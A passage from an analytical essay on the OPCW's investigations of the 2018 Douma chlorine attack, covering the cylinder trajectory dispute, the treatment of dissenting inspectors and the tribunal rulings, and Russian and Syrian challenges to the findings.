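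Still, it is reasonable to ask whether a helicopter would have flown so low over a battle. Russia said that Syrian helicopters did not cross towns below 2,000 m, and that one flying at 200 m would inevitably be shot down. Bellingcat replied that a low helicopter can be harder to target, especially at night. But witnesses told the FFM that there was still some light at about 19:00, when they heard what sounded like falling barrels.

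Both sides can agree that the cylinders did not fall from 2,000 m. One of the FFM's experts calculated that a cylinder hitting the roof at Location 4 at 125 m/s or more would also have damaged the bedroom floor, and in the IIT's simulations, a cylinder dropped from about 1,000 m reaches that speed. So if a helicopter dropped the cylinder, it was below 1,000 m, and the flat landing suggests that it was much lower. The biggest gap in the IIT's account is that it infers this from the damage alone and cites no radar track, recording or witness that independently shows a helicopter at that height.

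The drop height is more open to dispute for the terrace cylinder. If the cylinder hit the wall first, it lost speed there and could have fallen from higher up, perhaps even from the 500 m that Henderson assumed. The FFM used this collision to explain why the cylinder did not fall through the hole. The IIT could not determine whether the collision happened, and its trajectory model does not work for the terrace if it did.

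At Location 4, the IIT has a good answer to the objection that the cylinder could not fit through the hole. Before impact, the cylinder and frame were 1.5 cm longer than the hole, but the fins bent and the damaged assembly was only about 150 cm long. Bellingcat and Forensic Architecture, a research group that reconstructs events from images, checked a drawing in Henderson's document and found that it showed the cylinder as about 8 cm too long.

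The bounce is less convincing. In the IIT's account, the cylinder turned partway over after breaking through the roof, hit the floor slowly, bounced and kept turning until it landed on the bed facing the other way. It may also have been spinning around its long axis, which would help explain why it moved diagonally. The IIT's experts called this possible, and a rough calculation supports them on the height of the bounce. Even if the roof had almost stopped the cylinder, it would have fallen another 3 m and hit the floor at nearly 8 m/s, and it would need to rebound at only about 3 m/s to reach a bed half a metre high. It is harder to explain how it moved across the room.

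The IIT says that the bed was as unlikely a resting place as any other spot in the room. This argument is weak because a spot under the hole would be much more likely than one on the far side. Robinson, in *The Continuing Deception Over the Douma Alleged Chemical Weapons Attack*, argues that the IIT's report contains, but does not resolve, the anomalies that the dissenting inspectors had identified. He has a point about the bounce. But the cylinder's position is also odd if somebody staged the scene, since the obvious place to leave it would have been under the hole.

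A fall is considerably more likely than manual placement at both buildings. It explains both the holes and the dents, whereas manual placement requires two roofs with suitable holes and two cylinders that were already suitably damaged. The evidence at Location 4 is harder to reconcile with a fall because the cylinder would have had to bounce.

### What outsiders still cannot check

Russia asked the OPCW for the FFM's three studies, and the OPCW refused, to protect the experts. Russia then said it wanted only the experts' reasoning, not their names, and the OPCW refused again. Alexander Shulgin, Russia's ambassador to the OPCW, described these refusals in a January 2020 statement and said he suspected that the studies did not exist. Nebenzia (2020) circulated the statement at the UN in *Cartas idénticas de fecha 4 febrero de 2020 dirigidas al Secretario General*. Shulgin's suspicion is hard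 to believe now that the IIT has described the studies' contents, including the disagreement about height, but the OPCW invited it by withholding calculations that it could have published without the names.

The IIT does not name its experts either. It has published the cylinder's estimated weight, diameter, centre of mass and resistance to rotation, so another engineer could build a similar trajectory model. But it left out the aerodynamic values, the concrete strengths it tested and the detailed results of the drop trials. Henderson's leaked document is a summary that also omits most of the data behind his simulations. Forensic Architecture has put its 3D models of the cylinders and both sites online, so anyone can check sizes and positions, but not how the concrete would break. Syria later reported that both cylinders had been destroyed, so nobody can measure them again.

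## How did the OPCW treat inspectors who dissented?

The OPCW published nothing about Henderson's assessment, so it reached the public through a leak. The OPCW also left out the objections of Brendan Whelan, a chemist and the main author of the Douma report's first draft. It later censured both men for breaking its confidentiality rules. Whelan appealed to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO), which hears staff disputes from many international bodies, and won. His victory drew public attention in April 2026.

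### The disputed draft

Whelan travelled to Damascus with the FFM in April 2018 but never visited Douma, because he had not completed the training for field work. He began writing up the team's findings at its command post. The journalist Brian Whitaker, a persistent critic of the dissenters, writes in Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal's ruling proves them right* that Whelan's draft ran to more than 100 pages and left important questions open.

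Maté (2026), in *'Highly Protected'*, gives the dissenters' account of what happened next. The team and its leader had approved the draft for publication in June 2018, including the German toxicologists' opinion that the deaths did not look like chlorine poisoning. Senior officials then tried to replace it with a version that claimed evidence of chemical weapons use. Whelan discovered this at the last minute, protested by email and stopped the release. In Whitaker's less dramatic account, managers published parts of the draft as a 34-page interim report and held back the rest for further analysis.

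The two accounts are largely compatible. The published interim report left the meaning of the laboratory results open, so Whelan's protest seems to have had some effect. The OPCW later said he had confirmed in writing that he and the other drafters agreed to the published version, so it is hard to argue that the OPCW issued the interim report over his objections. But his agreement in July 2018 does not mean he accepted the final report, which came out six months after his contract ended.

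The OPCW left the German opinion out of both its interim and final reports. Whitaker reasonably sees nothing odd in leaving unresolved material out of an interim report, but the OPCW had about nine months to answer the opinion before the final report.

Whelan also says managers shut him out while he was still on the team. In mid-July 2018, member states sent the team leader questions about the interim report. The OPCW told the tribunal that Whelan came to the office every day demanding to see the questions, and that the leader refused because Whelan had handed over his Douma material on 12 July. Whelan replies that he asked once. He quotes a letter in which the Director-General, Fernando Arias, wrote that Whelan had remained part of the team until he completed a handover "by 3 August 2018". If the quotation is accurate, the 12 July handover was a poor reason for refusing to show the questions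 to Whelan, the report's main author.

Henderson also complained that on 5 July three American officials briefed the team on findings that they believed proved the attack. In April 2020 the Permanent Mission of the Syrian Arab Republic to the OPCW asked in its *Note Verbal* (2020) whether this meeting had taken place. The OPCW answered only in general terms, saying that the Executive Council had called on states to give the FFM relevant information and that the FFM met states on that basis. Investigators should hear evidence from any government that has it. But the United States had bombed Syria over this attack, and a published record of the meeting would have made it easier to judge whether the Americans were supplying evidence or applying pressure.

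### Henderson's study and the leak

Henderson was serving at the Damascus command post when the FFM arrived. He helped take samples at a hospital, measure one site and process the cylinders. The OPCW later asked him to list the information it held on the cylinders and decide what further studies would require.

According to the OPCW's report on the affair, he contacted engineering companies in July 2018 without permission, and the FFM's leader told him to stop approaching outsiders. In August he recruited university professors anyway, telling them that the OPCW was officially engaging them. The next month, a senior official who did not know about the leader's instruction gave him written permission to work with a university. He told this official that he would share only public material. He met the professors twice while on leave and emailed them from his personal account. On the USB drive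 he gave the professors, investigators found files classified as "Highly Protected", the OPCW's most sensitive category.

The professors wrote a report on one of the cylinders, and Henderson used it in his assessment. He showed the assessment to at least seven colleagues who, in the OPCW's view, had no need to see it. Al-Bab reports that managers told him that the assessment touched on responsibility for the attack, which was outside the FFM's mandate, and that he should pass it to the newly created IIT.

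The Working Group on Syria, Propaganda and Media, a group of academics critical of the OPCW, published the assessment online around 13 May 2019. Two days later the OPCW suspended Henderson, whose contract was about to end, and had him escorted from the building. Whitaker also notes that Russia had made very similar points about the cylinders in a letter to the OPCW on 26 April, which suggests that Russia may have seen the assessment before it was published.

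On 28 May, Arias told member states that he had enough information to authorise an investigation and that he stood by the final report's "impartial and professional conclusions", SABC News reported.

### Whelan's letters

By then, Whelan had been trying to reach Arias for more than two months. By his own account, he wrote in March 2019 to complain that the final report omitted the German opinion and the finding that trichlorophenol levels in the samples were no higher than in the natural environment. He said he was objecting to how the OPCW had selected its evidence, not disputing whether a chemical attack had happened.

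Whelan received no reply. In April he asked a senior director to arrange a private meeting and offered to fly to the Netherlands. The Director-General's chief of cabinet told him to write again, and said a meeting might be possible depending on what he wrote. Whelan thought the chief of cabinet had a conflict of interest, having represented France at the OPCW when France joined the strikes on Syria.

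Arias answered on 7 June. Whelan says the letter addressed none of his concerns and reminded him of his secrecy agreement. In August he emailed two officials who had been with him at the meeting with the German toxicologists to ask for help reaching Arias. They forwarded the message to the chief of cabinet, who replied, "DG's instructions are to not engage with this person". The OPCW told Whelan the same day that he was a suspect in the leak.

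By August this instruction had an ordinary explanation, since lawyers commonly advise managers not to discuss a case with someone under investigation. That explanation does not cover the months before the inquiry, when Whelan was making a specific complaint that the OPCW could have checked against its own files.

### What the inquiry found

The formal inquiry ran from July 2019 to February 2020. According to Melono (2020), in *Opening Remarks by the OPCW Deputy Director-General*, Arias put his deputy in charge, with two outside investigators to help her. The investigators interviewed 29 people and examined emails and other electronic records. Henderson declined to take part, and Whelan set conditions that the OPCW considered incompatible with its procedures.

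The OPCW's report called Henderson Inspector A and Whelan Inspector B. The investigators concluded that Henderson had given confidential information to people who were not entitled to it, created a clear risk of further disclosure and failed to act with integrity. They accused Whelan of discussing Highly Protected information, after he had left the OPCW, with staff who had no need to know it. They found too little evidence that either man had sent the assessment to the website, so the inquiry never established who was responsible for the leak that had prompted it.

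Arias went further when he presented the report to member states on 6 February 2020. He described the two as "individuals who could not accept that their views were not backed by evidence" and called their conclusions wrong. The inquiry had not examined whether their conclusions were right. Four months later, the OPCW told Syria's permanent mission that the scope of the investigation "was not to assess the content of the information". His judgement of their science therefore had no support from the inquiry, and he was defending a report issued under his own authority.

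Henderson had given his side on 20 January, at an informal meeting of Security Council members that Russia convened. He said in Henderson (2020), *Statement by Ian Henderson*, that he was not a whistleblower and disliked the term. The Russian summary circulated by the United Nations (2020) records him as saying the team had "serious misgivings" by July 2018 about whether a chemical attack had occurred, and that science and engineering should settle the matter.

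He also said that, apart from one paramedic, nobody on the core team that wrote the final report had gone to Douma. Syria asked the OPCW to confirm or deny this, but the OPCW did neither in its reply. The question matters because inspectors who had seen the rooms might have noticed if the team had misread a photograph or measurement.

The OPCW and Syria also disagreed about whether Henderson had belonged to the FFM. The OPCW said he had not, and that the mandates for its deployments did not include his name. Syria cited an OPCW notification of 27 April 2018 that listed him among the inspectors due to visit a warehouse in Douma. He could have joined visits without formally being a member. His status affects what information he was entitled to see, but not whether his calculations were right.

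### The tribunal's ruling

*Whistleblower Vindicated*, a short summary by Almassian that is sympathetic to Whelan, reports that the tribunal set aside the OPCW's 2020 and 2022 disciplinary decisions against him. The tribunal found that the OPCW had not properly informed him of the charges and had denied him due process before penalizing him. It awarded him €20,000 in moral damages, for harm other than financial loss, and €2,000 in costs. Al-Bab adds that Whelan had initially sought €350,000, and that nobody outside the case seemed to notice the ruling for about six months.

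The finding about the charges fits the published record. The OPCW had told Whelan that he was a suspect in the leak, and he says that it punished him for contributing to the leak and barred him from working there again. But its published report found insufficient evidence that he had leaked the assessment and instead condemned him for conversations with staff. If he had prepared to answer the accusation of leaking, he couldn't have properly defended himself against this different one.

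Commentators differ on what the OPCW has to withdraw. Maté says the decision against Whelan. Whitaker's impression is that the tribunal wanted the inquiry's report withdrawn, and he notes that the report was still on the OPCW's website when he wrote. If Whitaker is right, the OPCW would also have to take down its published case against Henderson, though only Whelan's complaint was before the tribunal.

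Whitaker is right that the case was about disciplinary procedure, not whether the dissenters' claims about Douma were true, although their supporters greeted the ruling as a vindication of those claims. Almassian also accepts that the tribunal did not rule on the full dispute over the evidence. None of these commentators reports a finding that Whelan had kept to the confidentiality rules.

Whelan calls the ruling the correction of a single wrong. He considers what the OPCW disclosed in its defence more important, including its statement that the final report did not include the toxicologists' information and the instruction not to engage with him. This is a better argument than the claim that the judges endorsed his view of Douma. The disclosures support his complaints that the OPCW omitted evidence and avoided him, but they do not show that anyone staged the attack or that managers were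 following a foreign government's wishes.

The tribunal does not routinely side with employees who challenge their organisation. The Whistleblowing International Network's *Public Statement on ILOAT Judgement in the case of Dr Franscesco Zambon* describes how the tribunal declined to recognise a World Health Organization official as a whistleblower, although the organisation's own appeal board had thought he was probably entitled to protection. Whelan's success therefore carries some weight as a judgement on the OPCW's procedures. But it took him about six years, far too long for such an appeal to help correct a report before governments act on it.

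### Secrecy, scientific merit and the lack of a channel

Henderson probably breached confidentiality. The evidence from the USB drive is specific, and the permission he obtained in September covered only public material, though the OPCW's investigators are the only source for most of the details. The published case against Whelan is weaker because it does not describe what he told his former colleagues. But in October 2019 he went to Brussels under the name "Alex" and presented his evidence to the Courage Foundation's panel. Al-Bab calls this an apparently flagrant breach, which is fair because Whelan's secrecy agreement still applied. The inquiry's report does not mention the meeting.

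Henderson's case for manual placement is weaker than the case for a fall, but Whelan had good reason to object to the omission of the German opinion. Arias argued that both men had incomplete information. This is a serious point against Henderson, who had not seen the witness interviews, the laboratory results or the other engineers' work. It is less persuasive against Whelan's main complaint, because he had attended the meeting with the toxicologists and could see that the final report did not mention the meeting.

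Whelan's public claims went further than his documents. According to news reports, he said his draft described Douma as "a non chemical-related event". Whitaker points out that the draft listed this only as one possible explanation for the deaths and did not rule out a chemical attack.

Neither man appears to have had a formal way to record a scientific disagreement and receive a reasoned answer. Whelan had to get past the Director-General's staff. Henderson got an answer only when the IIT discussed his assessment in its 2023 report, almost four years after the FFM published its conclusions. The inquiry did not lead the OPCW to create a procedure for handling such disagreements. The remedies in the OPCW's report were more confidentiality training, annual declarations by staff that they understood the rules, and a review of those rules against the practice of six other organisations.

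### The removal of José Bustani

A dissent procedure run by the Director-General works only if the Director-General is independent too, and the OPCW had an early warning about this. José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became its first Director-General in 1997. In May 2000, a year before his first term was due to end, the member states reappointed him by acclamation for a second term that was to run until May 2005.

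In February 2002 the United States, a major contributor to the OPCW's budget, asked Bustani to resign. It accused him of poor financial management, a lack of transparency and damaging staff morale. On 21 March it put a motion of no confidence to the Executive Council. Seventeen members voted for it, five voted against and 18 abstained. The motion failed because it needed two thirds of all Council members, or 28 of the 41 (Stanič, 2004, *Bustani v. Organisation For the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Judgment No. 2232*).

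The United States then called for a special session of the Conference, where the threshold was two thirds of members "present and voting". On 22 April the Conference dismissed Bustani by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. Abstentions do not count as votes under that rule, so the majority was 87%, although slightly fewer than half of the 98 participating states voted for dismissal. Under the Council's rule, the motion would have failed again.

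Bustani complained to the ILO Administrative Tribunal, which later heard Whelan's case too. The OPCW argued that he was not a staff member and that the tribunal could not review a political decision. *Judgment No. 2232*, delivered in July 2003, rejected both arguments. The judges held that ending an international civil servant's appointment early is an administrative decision even when the reasons are political. They said that if member states could dismiss the head of an organisation at their own discretion, officials would be vulnerable to "pressures and to political change".

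The judges accepted that grave misconduct might justify a dismissal, but only after the accused had a chance to defend himself before an independent and impartial body. Bustani had answered the American charges, but he had no such hearing. The tribunal set the dismissal aside. Bustani had not asked for his job back, and the tribunal awarded him his lost pay up to May 2005, less any money he had received on leaving, plus €50,000 in moral damages and €5,000 in costs.

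Bustani had also claimed that the Conference acted under an American threat to withhold funding. The judges did not need to rule on this, because the lack of a fair procedure was enough to annul his dismissal. But they wrote that the Conference had felt bound to dismiss him at the "insistent request" of the United States.

Bustani later joined the critics of the Douma investigation. Consortium News quotes him as saying that "convincing evidence of irregular behavior" had confirmed suspicions he already held. He had left the OPCW 16 years before the attack and had no direct knowledge of the investigation. His own case shows that a powerful member could force out a Director-General, but it is not evidence that anyone put similar pressure on Arias over Douma.

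### The case for a formal dissent procedure

Because the OPCW published no minority view, outsiders learned about the disagreement in fragments, from people campaigning against the report. WikiLeaks published the first of Whelan's documents about a month after the Brussels meeting, and nine more over the next several weeks. Whitaker writes that the unseen draft acquired an almost mythical reputation in the meantime. Readers could not check what it contained, and the OPCW had provided no account of its own to compare with the rumours.

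The secrecy also made an ordinary scientific disagreement look like a cover-up. Specialists often disagree about difficult evidence, and a report that describes the disagreement gives readers a better idea of how certain its conclusion is. The final Douma report could have described the German toxicologists' opinion and Henderson's assessment in a few paragraphs.

The Courage Foundation's panel proposed letting everyone involved in the investigation report differing observations in a forum of member states. Syria wanted a briefing with all the experts and inspectors present. Either proposal would have let governments hear from the dissenters directly, but it would also have exposed inspectors to questioning by the governments they were investigating, which might have led some to keep quiet.

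A written procedure for objections would be safer. Before publication, any inspector or consulted expert could submit an objection that identified the disputed finding, the evidence for the objection and any relevant evidence the objector had not seen. The team leader would have to answer in writing by a fixed date. If they still disagreed, the OPCW would publish both texts without names in an annex to the report, after removing anything that could identify a witness or laboratory. An inspector who used this procedure would not need to recruit outside professors in secret, and the OPCW would have a stronger case for punishing anyone who leaked documents instead.

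Confidentiality would still cause problems. On a small team, governments might guess who had written an objection, and a state under investigation could press one of its nationals to submit an objection. Publishing the evidence and the team's answer together would reduce the harm, because readers could judge the argument without knowing its author. Russia would certainly have quoted a minority annex on Douma, but it quoted the leaked documents anyway, and those came without the team's reply.

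Someone other than the Director-General would also have to enforce the procedure. In Whelan's case, the same official received the complaint, ordered the inquiry, presented its results and imposed the penalty. An independent reviewer with a fixed term could check that every objection received an answer and hear claims of retaliation within weeks. Member states would also have to protect the reviewer from dismissal by guaranteeing the kind of hearing that Bustani never had.

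## How did Russia and Syria contest the investigations?

Russia and Syria denied the attack long before the dissenting inspectors' documents became public, and Russia called it staged before any OPCW inspector had entered Douma. Both governments later used the documents.

### The two governments' case

In *Statement by the Head of the Russian Delegation*, Shulgin (2018) told the Executive Council on 16 April 2018 that there had been no chemical incident in Douma. He said Russian military specialists had visited the sites and the hospital, taken samples and interviewed patients, and had found no witnesses, no poisoned patients and no remains of chemical munitions. In his account, the British secret service had planned a provocation to justify the air strikes of 14 April, and the White Helmets, whom Western governments fund, had staged it. He said Russia and Syria had repeatedly warned that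 such a provocation was coming.

Both governments also argued that Syria had little to gain from using chlorine and a lot to lose, because its army had almost taken Douma. Five years later, in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Milad Atieh*, Atieh (2023) was still asking what good it would have done when the fighters were about to leave anyway. The question is reasonable, but talks on a surrender had collapsed the day before the attack, and Jaysh al-Islam agreed to surrender the morning after. A chlorine attack could therefore have served to break the last resistance, though this doesn't prove that anyone ordered one.

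By July 2018 Russia was also attacking the OPCW's methods. *Statement by H.E. Ambassador A.V. Shulgin* (2018) complained that the FFM treated whatever the White Helmets supplied as infallible, investigated from a distance and paid almost no attention to chain of custody. Russia's UN mission has quoted a man who said he was told to hold an oxygen mask to his face in Douma's hospital for a fake chlorine scene. The mission dates such scenes to before April 2018, so they would show at most that the White Helmets could stage an attack. The White Helmets have accused Russia of spreading disinformation and intimidating witnesses.

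After the IIT named the Syrian air force in 2023, Atieh argued that the team had started with the accusation and then looked for accounts to support it. He also said the team had ignored the two dissenting inspectors and Theodore Postol, an MIT scientist who had criticised the FFM's account of the cylinders.

### Complaints with some substance

The objection to remote investigation was fair for Khan Shaykhun, which the FFM never visited, but much weaker for Douma, where inspectors went to both buildings. Russia itself counted only 11 samples from witnesses among the 44 that laboratories analysed, in a note the OPCW answered in May 2019. The IIT worked from a distance only because Syria refused to let it in.

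There was good reason to be cautious about the White Helmets. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Fact-Finding Mission* (2019), they kept the bodies inside Location 2 overnight. The next morning, first responders laid the bodies in the street, doused them with water and took them to be prepared for burial. The group Russia accuses of staging the scene therefore controlled some of the most important evidence for the first night. Any rescue service would have been in the same position, and the FFM had no substitute for these rescuers' accounts of what they had seen.

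Russia also objected to how the OPCW had shared its samples with Syria. It said the OPCW had split them in the Netherlands and handed over Syria's portions only under pressure, six months after the FFM finished work in Douma. The OPCW replied that its agreement with Syria set no time or place for splitting samples or handing them over, and it did not dispute the six months. Russia's objection to the delay was reasonable, because a duplicate sample protects against false results only if the other side gets it while it still contains the chemicals. But Atieh's long list of objections in 2023 included no results from Syria's own portions.

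The FFM left another gap in its evidence at a warehouse in Douma that Syria had asked it to inspect. Syria said armed groups had made chemical weapons there. The inspectors found signs of explosives production and no sign of chemical weapons. They also found a yellow cylinder that Syria said contained chlorine, but they did not test its contents because they judged it too dangerous to open the valve. They noted that it differed from the cylinders at Locations 2 and 4. If it did hold chlorine, the armed groups had access to the gas, which they would have needed to stage the attack.

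The IIT thought that the people who died on the upper floors of Location 2 had fled upwards from the basement. Atieh replied that they would have run outside. This is one of his stronger objections, because the FFM found that the main staircase does not reach the basement, whose only entrance opens onto the street. For the IIT's theory to hold, people must have left the basement for the street and then gone back into the building, which heavy shelling could explain.

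The charge that the IIT started from its conclusion is partly true, because the team is designed to take the FFM's findings as its starting point. But the OPCW listed four scenarios at the start of the IIT's report, including one in which no chemical attack took place and somebody used chemicals afterwards to fake one. The complaint is stronger against the FFM, which left the German toxicologists' opinion out of its final report.

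The United States, Britain and France had also reached their conclusion early, blaming Syria and bombing it on the day the FFM arrived in Damascus. Kalamanov, a Russian delegate, complained to the state news agency TASS that the FFM's report did not mention the strikes. The strikes did not affect the samples, but they made it easier for Russia to argue that the result was settled in advance.

### A week's wait in Damascus

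The FFM team reached Damascus on 14 April but did not enter Douma until 21 April, although Syria had requested the visit and Russia had supported the request. According to the OPCW, Syrian and Russian officials told the inspectors that security problems remained, and Syria offered to bring 22 witnesses to Damascus in the meantime. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, reportedly blamed a missing UN permit. A UN spokesman replied that it had given all the necessary clearances and had refused the team nothing, according to The Times of Israel's *UN says it has given permits for Syria probe*.

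The claim about the permit was apparently wrong, but the town was dangerous. UN security staff agreed with Syria and Russia about the risks, which included mines and fighters still hiding there. When the staff scouted the sites on 17 or 18 April (the OPCW has given both dates), a hostile crowd gathered, and somebody shot at them and set off a grenade. Two people reportedly died, and a Russian soldier was injured. The OPCW (2018) then told the Council that the inspectors would go in only with the UN's approval.

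The Arms Control Association's *OPCW Confirms Chlorine Use. It's Time to Assign Blame* concluded that Russia and Syria had probably tried to impede the investigation. This is plausible for the first three or four days of the wait. The rest of the wait is explained by the shooting, and the OPCW never said who was responsible for that.

The gas and the bodies were gone before the OPCW had assembled its team, so the delay did less damage than it might have. But every extra day gave people more time to disturb the scene. Witnesses told the FFM that nobody had secured Location 2 and that many people had been able to reach the cylinder.

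Syria also restricted access once the inspectors were inside. At Location 2, its officials did not open several locked apartments that the team wanted to see, saying they had no authority to force the doors. Syria was able to offer 22 witnesses within two days, so it could presumably have found someone to open the apartments. The inspectors saw the terrace, the apartment below it and the basement, but they could not compel Syria to show them the rest. They could only report the refusal to headquarters that evening and publish it later.

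Syria and the OPCW share responsibility for the missing autopsies more evenly. Syria said that exhumation required approval from judicial, religious and medical bodies, and that the Secretariat had never followed up on Syria's reply. The OPCW answered that it had not meant to blame Syria.

### The operation against the OPCW's networks

On 13 April 2018, the day before the FFM reached Damascus, Dutch military intelligence stopped four officers of Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, beside the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague. The Netherlands expelled them, and its defence ministry made the case public that October. The ministry said the men had arrived on diplomatic passports on 10 April and had parked a hire car at the hotel next door, with equipment in the boot for breaking into the OPCW's wireless network. Russia denied that they had attacked anything, and Lavrov called their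 trip routine.

The OPCW was then dealing with both Salisbury and Douma, and the Dutch could not show which case the officers were targeting. Salisbury seems more likely, because no Douma samples existed yet. The Dutch also said the men had planned to travel on to Spiez, the Swiss laboratory whose results Lavrov claimed to know the next day.

This operation targeted the OPCW itself. An intruder in its network could have exposed the witnesses and laboratories whose names it keeps secret. The Dutch said they stepped in before the officers did serious damage. The OPCW's protection came from the host country's counter-intelligence service, which it does not control.

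### The witnesses in The Hague

On 26 April 2018 Russia and Syria brought a group of Douma residents, 16 by Russia's later count, to The Hague to tell OPCW member states that there had been no chemical attack. In *Introductory Statement by the Permanent Representative of the Russian Federation*, Shulgin (2018) promised "undeniable proofs" that the White Helmets had fabricated a widely broadcast video of children being treated at the hospital. An 11-year-old boy who resembled a child in the video said people at the hospital had poured water on him and he did not know why (The Moscow Times, *Russia Condemned Over Obscene Douma Chemical Attack Denial*, 2018). France's ambassador called the event "obscene".

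The boy may well have been telling the truth. One witness told the FFM that a stranger had run into the emergency department shouting "Chemical! Chemical!", and that bystanders had panicked and started undressing and washing people. The FFM noted that none of the children in photographs from the hospital appeared ill. Some of the patients on film had probably not breathed chlorine, and governments that treated the video as proof of an attack were careless. But the evidence for the 43 deaths did not depend on this video, since most witnesses placed the dead in and around Location 2. The FFM also did not base its conclusion on material from the internet.

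According to The Intercept (2018), the OPCW said it had urged Russia to let the inspectors interview the witnesses first and to hold the briefing after the FFM had finished. Russia disputed this in a statement circulated through the OPCW, saying that the Director-General's letter had only suggested a later date. Even by Russia's account, it held the briefing earlier than he wanted.

Russia later said that the FFM had interviewed ten of the 16 in Damascus two days before the briefing. The OPCW would neither confirm nor deny this, because it does not reveal whom it has interviewed. If Russia was right, the inspectors had already heard from those ten before they spoke in public. But people who have spoken in public beside their government's officials can't easily tell investigators something different afterwards.

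The FFM treated the statements made in The Hague like any other video found online. Russia objected that the FFM was neglecting valuable witnesses, but this approach was sensible because inspectors could not tell from a staged public appearance whether anyone had put pressure on the speakers. It limited what Russia could achieve by presenting witnesses publicly, though it did not protect the interviews in Damascus.

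### What witnesses have said since December 2024

After Assad fell, two doctors and a nurse who had treated the wounded in Douma said his government had forced them to lie to the OPCW. In AFP's *Syrian medics say were coerced into false chemical attack testimony* (2024), they describe being summoned to national security headquarters in Damascus. One doctor, Hassan Oyoun, said the investigator had a gun on the table, pointing towards him. The other, Mohammed al-Hanash, said officials told him they knew where his family lived.

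The three then had to repeat their answers on camera, and state television broadcast an edited version. When the FFM came to interview them at a hotel, the authorities put recorders in their pockets or ordered them to record the conversation on their phones. The authorities later sent them to The Hague via Moscow. The three had expected to meet investigators in private but instead appeared before the member states.

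The FFM conducted 13 of its 39 interviews in Damascus. If Russia's figure of ten is right, most of those interviewees later appeared in The Hague. Several medical workers told the FFM that their patients had suffered from dust and smoke, and Oyoun now says he gave that explanation because he could not tell the truth. The FFM did not publish who said what, but some of its evidence against a chemical attack probably came from people under threat. A private room and a signed consent form did not protect witnesses who were carrying a recorder. Their testimony did not decide the outcome because the FFM had sent a second team elsewhere and held the other 26 interviews outside Syria.

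Those 26 people may have had biases of their own, since many had left a town that Assad's forces had besieged for years. The three medics now have a reason to say they were forced to support Assad's version publicly, because Syria's new rulers come from the armed opposition. Their accounts are still credible, because they are specific and fit what the IIT reported almost two years earlier, that several sources had described threats against medical staff and first responders. If the secret recordings survive in the security services' archives, investigators could use them to check the medics' accounts.

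Tawfik Diab describes similar treatment in The World's *Survivors of Assad regime's chemical attacks are demanding justice*. He says he lost his wife, their four children, his brother and his brother's five children. About ten days after the attack, while the inspectors were still waiting in Damascus, security forces took him to a military branch, set up a mock television interview, and made him deny the chemical attack and say that the opposition had killed his children. He says Russian soldiers watched from the side. This suggests that some Russians knew about the coercion, but not that Russia organised it.

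All this weakens the testimony that nothing happened, but it adds little to the evidence that a chemical attack took place. None of the three medics told AFP that he had seen a cylinder fall. Diab says one fell from the sky, but he was at his tyre shop at the time. Their accounts do not establish whether chlorine could have killed people so quickly, how a cylinder ended up on the bed at Location 4, or who gave an order. They also do not show that everyone who appeared in The Hague was lying.

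Reem al Dere, a survivor from the basement, told The World that some of her neighbours had run upstairs to find clean air, and that they were the ones who died. This supports the IIT against Atieh's claim that people would have stayed outside. But she also said she escaped through a tunnel to a medical point, whereas the FFM's witnesses said that people who headed for the tunnel entrance had died. Her memory of the route may be unreliable after seven years, or conditions may have differed from one minute to the next.

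### Explanations that changed

In April 2018 Russia said there had been no chemicals and no munitions. Within days, the FFM's inspectors had photographed a gas cylinder in each building. In March 2019 Syria suggested that somebody had put a cylinder on the bed and opened its valve. The next month Russia wrote that it did not dispute that there might be chlorine on the cylinders, but thought it highly probable that somebody had placed both by hand. In 2023 Atieh asked whether somebody had spread chlorine on the wood of the bed, while also arguing that chlorine had not killed the victims.

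Russia also changed whom it blamed, even within one speech. In April 2018, Shulgin told the Council that Washington had written the script and played the leading role. A few minutes later, he said British intelligence had planned the operation, "perhaps" with American participation.

The FFM also changed its explanation as evidence came in, which is not a fault in itself. But Shulgin had presented Russia's first version as established fact and mocked Western governments for saying only "highly likely". Russia's 2019 note did not explain how its specialists had missed two yellow cylinders about 1.4 metres long, one of them in a building that Russian officers had visited on 9 April.

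Russia also increasingly relied on other people's material. Al-Bab (2020) described a January 2020 Russian presentation as a compilation of leaks and allegations that had circulated online for months. Some of that material was serious, including Henderson's assessment. Mixing it with weaker claims forced the OPCW either to answer everything or to look evasive.

This challenged the step from evidence to conclusion. The IIT responded by turning each version into a scenario with consequences it could test. This worked reasonably well, and neither Russia nor Syria did as much to test its own theories. But the IIT published the results almost five years after the attack, when many people had already made up their minds.

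### Unanswered requests and the lost cylinders

Syria refused to deal with the IIT from the start because it held that the Conference had no power to create the team. On 22 December 2021 the Secretariat asked Syria for any concrete information or leads on Douma and offered to meet its representatives at a place of their choosing. Syria had not replied when the IIT published its report 13 months later. Russia answered a similar request in February 2022, but only to say that the team was unlawful and that Russia had no duty to cooperate.

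The Convention obliges its members to cooperate with the Secretariat, but the IIT cannot compel anyone to hand over evidence. When Syria refused to cooperate, the IIT used the FFM's samples and the two governments' earlier letters and speeches instead. The refusal also hurt Syria's own case, because its officials passed up the chance to present any evidence of staging they had, such as flight logs showing where the helicopters had been that evening.

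The most serious loss was the two cylinders, which Syria had taken in 2018 for its own investigation. On 9 July 2021, about six months after the IIT began work on Douma, Syria told the OPCW that the cylinders no longer existed. According to the Director-General's monthly reports, Syria said an attack on a military site had destroyed them on 8 June. The Secretariat had last inspected them at a different site, about 60 km away, and had told Syria not to move them without the Secretariat's written consent. Syria reported the move only when it reported the destruction.

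Syria had moved the cylinders against instructions while an investigation was under way, whether or not it wanted them destroyed. It also never shared the results of its own investigation, for which it had taken them. The FFM had tagged, measured, photographed and sampled both cylinders in 2018, so the IIT still had evidence to work with. But a tag does not stop a government from moving an object in its custody, and the OPCW had left both cylinders in Syria for three years.

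Engineers can no longer cut into the metal to see how it bent, which might have helped them distinguish a fall from rough handling. Syria's arguments have also become harder to check. In 2023 Atieh maintained that one cylinder had kept its valve, its front ring and 30% of its chlorine, and therefore could not have fallen through a roof. Anyone testing that claim now has to rely on photographs and the notes of inspectors whom Syria accused of falsifying facts.

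## How is a perpetrator identified, and who has the authority to do it?

Engineers may agree that a chlorine cylinder fell from a helicopter without knowing whose helicopter it was. To name a perpetrator, investigators have to connect the weapon to an aircraft, the aircraft to a base, and the base to whoever gave the orders. They also need a mandate to publish their conclusion, and Russia contested that mandate as persistently as it did the evidence.

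### From a cylinder to an air force

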